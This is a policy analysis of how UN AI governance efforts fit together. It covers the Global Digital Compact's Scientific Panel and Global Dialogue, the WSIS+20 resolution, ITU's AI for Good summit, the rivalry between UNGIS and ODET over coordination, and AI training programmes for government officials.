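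| | Origin | Who runs it | Main work on AI | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Pact for the Future, 2024 | Independent experts (Panel); two ambassadors and a joint secretariat (Dialogue) | Scientific assessments and governance talks | General Assembly, in 2027 |
| WSIS | Summits of 2003 and 2005 | UN agencies, with UNGIS coordinating | Projects and training under the action lines | CSTD every year, General Assembly in 2035 |
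| AI for Good | ITU, 2017 | ITU, with other UN bodies and Switzerland | Showcases, training and groundwork for standards | ITU's member states |

### What came of the Compact

In the Compact's section on AI, governments promised to assess where the technology is heading, help countries' rules work together, build skills in developing countries, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. To do this, they committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. They also called on standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety and human rights, and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary funding options for AI training.

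Governments later reused some of this text in the WSIS+20 resolution. Paragraph 85, on training partnerships, open models and computing power, follows the Compact almost word for word, so the language on access that negotiators added in late 2025 mostly repeated an earlier promise.

The General Assembly set up both bodies in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, and the Panel presented its first report at the Dialogue in July 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, the Panel's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), in what appears to be a summary of the same report, lists AI-generated child abuse material and the environmental cost of AI infrastructure among the harms. It also counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and describes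 governance as largely voluntary and concentrated within companies. These findings are much blunter than the WSIS+20 resolution, probably because experts rather than diplomats wrote them.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its attendance, like the Forum's, is known only roughly. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

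The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
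- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set four priorities for the Dialogue: safety, red lines (limits that no one should cross in building or using AI), capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' list features capacity prominently and covers safety indirectly, but omits red lines and transparency. Participants were evidently closer to agreement on who should have access to AI than on what to prohibit, although the co-chairs decided what to count as convergence.

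The Dialogue cannot produce binding decisions. Its co-chairs write the summary without negotiating it, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out. That makes the summary more like the WSIS Forum's Chair's Summary than a resolution. Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) still calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

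### What AI for Good can do

ITU has held the AI for Good summit since 2017, now with more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss government. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* groups the agency's AI activities under solutions, skills and standards. The report was written for the ITU Council, which governs the agency between its main conferences. It also mentions a request for more funding for this work.

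ITU's most distinctive role is in standards. At the 2026 summit it announced a focus group on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the group will develop frameworks for agents' digital identity and for keeping their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. ITU focus groups prepare material for standards committees but do not adopt standards themselves. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

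The summit also hosted the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, and ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. The commissioners called for urgent action on the broad aims of trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, but the Commission has no power over states. Its membership also gives a large technology company a say in the platform's direction. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how the new focus group defines a trustworthy agent, though ITU's announcement doesn't give Benioff a role in that group.

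AI for Good has also covered governance. In July 2025, a year before the UN's Dialogue, ITU and 53 UN entities held an "AI Governance Dialogue" at the summit (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, 2025). The two co-chairs, a regulator from the United Arab Emirates and France's AI envoy, produced "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggests using the pillars as an input to the UN's Dialogue.

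The WSIS+20 resolution calls for the WSIS Forum to continue every year and commends ITU for the WSIS Prizes, but it does not mention AI for Good. The platform therefore has no duty under the resolution to report to the CSTD, and ITU can change the platform's priorities or sponsors without going through the WSIS review. AI for Good is not marginal, however, since the General Assembly placed the first Global Dialogue alongside the 2026 summit in resolution 79/325.

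ITU is accountable for AI for Good to its own member states, which set the agency's direction at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that 179 states took part in the latest conference, in November 2026, and reached consensus on priorities including AI, connectivity and space communications. They also adopted ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

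The ITU conference's work on AI emphasized standards. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* finds that ITU's closing announcement left open questions about the agency's role in internet governance. The conference could strengthen ITU's technical work on AI, but it could not decide who leads on the Global Digital Compact, because the Compact is a General Assembly agreement.

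### How the resolution links WSIS to the Compact

Governments call for "coherence" between WSIS and the Compact in three paragraphs of the WSIS+20 resolution. In paragraph 104, they suggest that the WSIS arrangements may need adjusting to achieve it. In paragraph 106, they warn against "wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes". The Forum's chair had raised the same worry about too many processes in 2024. Governments repeat the point in paragraph 120.

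Coherence alone would be easy to promise and hard to check, but governments attached three pieces of work to it:

- **A joint road map, due in April 2026.** Paragraph 122 gives UNGIS the task of showing the CSTD how WSIS and the Compact fit together.
- **A road map for each action line, due in April 2027.** Under paragraph 113, the agencies that lead the action lines must link them to the Compact and the UN's development goals, with possible targets and indicators.
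- **The Compact's own review, due later in 2027.** In paragraph 125, governments encourage the General Assembly to consider progress on coherence, with input from the CSTD, the Internet Governance Forum and the agencies that lead the action lines.

One part of the Compact, its work on data governance, is already handled within the WSIS system. Governments gave it to a CSTD working group, which must report to the General Assembly. For AI, they chose new bodies, which have no obvious place among the WSIS action lines.

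### Who should be in charge?

UN officials and governments disagree about whether the existing WSIS bodies should carry out the Compact. ITU has a strong position in the WSIS system because it hosts the Forum and serves as the secretariat of UNGIS. The newer arrangements centre on ODET, the UN's digital technology office, and a steering committee under the Secretary-General.

In July 2025, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body that oversees the CSTD, backed carrying out the Compact through WSIS. CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* reports that ECOSOC recommended that the agencies leading the action lines take on the Compact's commitments. ECOSOC also proposed a road map to "integrate" those commitments into the WSIS architecture, and the first draft of the WSIS+20 resolution repeated this proposal.

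In its comments on that draft, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) called the road map "redundant" because two similar documents already existed. UNGIS had matched the Compact's commitments to the action lines, and a UN working group had mapped who was implementing what. In the version UNCTAD published, for example, the Compact's promise to connect every school appears beside the Giga project, which ITU runs with UNICEF. ODET argued that a third map could cause more confusion.

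ODET also objected to placing the Compact, which it described as an agreement at the highest political level, under a "technical agreement" that ministers had adopted. It called this a "peculiar inversion" and added that some UN bodies working on the Compact answer to authorities outside WSIS.

The point about reporting lines is sound, particularly for the Panel and the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created. The argument from rank is weaker, because WSIS was a world summit and ODET notes in its own comments that the Assembly endorsed the Tunis Agenda. Neither agreement is legally binding, so rank would not determine how an agency does the work anyway.

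Several European governments preferred to use existing structures. Switzerland listed the integration of WSIS and the Compact among the strengths of the first draft. At a CSTD meeting in April 2026, the EU said the Compact should be "firmly anchored in the existing WSIS architecture", to avoid overlap and "the proliferation of new entities". Austria also wanted to carry out the two agreements together through existing processes. In a transcript from UNGIS (2025), a speaker who appears to represent UNESCO, since they refer to its culture conference as "our" own, supports putting the Compact's commitments into the action lines.

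They argue on practical grounds that agencies such as ITU, UNESCO and UNDP would do much of the work under either arrangement and have two decades of experience with WSIS. Small delegations would also have fewer meetings to follow. But the agencies making this argument would gain influence under their preferred arrangement, just as ODET would under the alternative.

CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* explains that by November 2025 the negotiators had moved from integrating the two agreements to aligning them. In the final text, they ask UNGIS only to "strengthen coherence". In paragraph 109 they "note" that ODET exists to facilitate coordination across the UN on digital cooperation, and in paragraph 121 they call for a stronger UNGIS as the UN's mechanism for "programme coordination on digital matters". The wording is a compromise that favours UNGIS. The negotiators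 did not choose a single coordinator, and both bodies can cite a paragraph that supports their role.

In its *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's overall review* (2026), ITU tells its Council that the Assembly reaffirmed WSIS as the UN's "guiding and central framework" for inclusive digital development. That phrase isn't in the resolution. In paragraph 18, governments make the narrower claim that the action lines are the main framework for carrying out the summit's vision, which leaves room for the Compact to have its own arrangements.

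The rivalry is limited, since ITU and ODET jointly chair the working group that oversees the Compact's implementation. CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) also names Bogdan-Martin as a co-coordinator of the Global Dialogue's secretariat, so ITU helps run the Compact's main AI forum even though that forum is outside WSIS.

### The road map and its reception

ITU, UNESCO and the UN's commission for Western Asia led the early drafting, according to a meeting summary from UNGIS (2026). The other members and observers then had two weeks to comment. A UNGIS presentation lists the document's contents as mandates, existing links between WSIS and the Compact, ways to improve coordination, a timeline, and an annex of current mechanisms.

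Delegates discussed the draft on 21 April 2026. CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026), a machine-made transcript, shows that they politely supported it but fairly consistently wanted more than it offered. Switzerland wanted a "2.0 version" with detailed timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes. Britain asked for an analysis of opportunities and challenges, and plans to deal with them. The EU said it was time "to move from mapping to implementation".

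Portugal thought the draft went beyond the agreed text in places and gave parts of the WSIS system too central a role. The same criticism fits ITU's account of the resolution. APC welcomed the document but regretted that it did not mention the UN's human rights and gender equality mechanisms. It warned that without wider participation, coherence could remain "confined to boardrooms in Geneva and New York".

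ODET, which had opposed the exercise, now called the draft "an excellent basis for further work". It asked UNGIS to add the 2027 Dialogue in New York, since the timeline included only the one in Geneva.

On 21 July, ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026) took note of the "first version" and called for yearly updates with timelines, responsibilities and measurable targets. It also welcomed the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly had only noted seven months earlier.

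ODET's warning about another map was largely right about the first version. But ODET had itself proposed that agencies add detailed milestones to the existing map, and in April the governments asked for much the same information in a different document. The action-line road maps in 2027 will be the real test, because an agency that sets a target for its own work is easier to hold to account than a group of 31 members.

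### One subject in all three: AI training for officials

The three overlap on training for government officials. Governments call for it in both the Compact and the WSIS+20 resolution, and AI for Good has the AI Skills Coalition, an education platform for policymakers, businesses, teachers and students.

The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which was responsible for delivering the mapping and the fellowship, is not part of WSIS, the Global Digital Compact or AI for Good. ITU says the group includes more than 50 UN bodies and that ITU and UNESCO share responsibility for it. But the group published its response to the WSIS+20 resolution on AI for Good's website, and under the resolution it was to report to the Global Dialogue, a product of the Compact.

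The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence has delivered the mapping, at least in a basic form. Its web page cites paragraph 86 of the resolution and lists training across the UN. The entries range from a two-day course for teachers to a UNESCO programme on AI and the law that has trained judges and other court staff from more than 165 countries. They also include a project for police in Mongolia that began in July 2023, well before the resolution. The list is useful as a directory, but it has no analysis of which countries or skills the courses miss, so it offers little help in deciding what to add.

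It is harder to tell whether the working group has met the request for a fellowship. The page lists several existing fellowships, including one for women diplomats from the UN's disarmament research institute, but no new joint scheme. The closest match is an "Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship", which covers course fees and helps officials develop AI services for the public. The entry doesn't include the name of the organisation behind it or its start date. The group has met the request if it set up this fellowship in response to the resolution, but if the scheme already existed, the group has so far only listed it.

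It is also unclear whether the group formally reported to the Dialogue. A UN transcript shows that officials from UNDP and the UN's disaster risk office introduced the session on AI divides as the working group's co-leads, but this does not establish that they presented a list of gaps and a plan to fill them.

The overlap need not be wasteful, since judges and diplomats need different courses. UNESCO's six-month programme on AI ethics, for instance, is for officials from Africa and small island states, who apply its assessment tools to problems in their own governments. A shared directory makes such courses easier to find, but the resolution provided no new money to pay for more of them.
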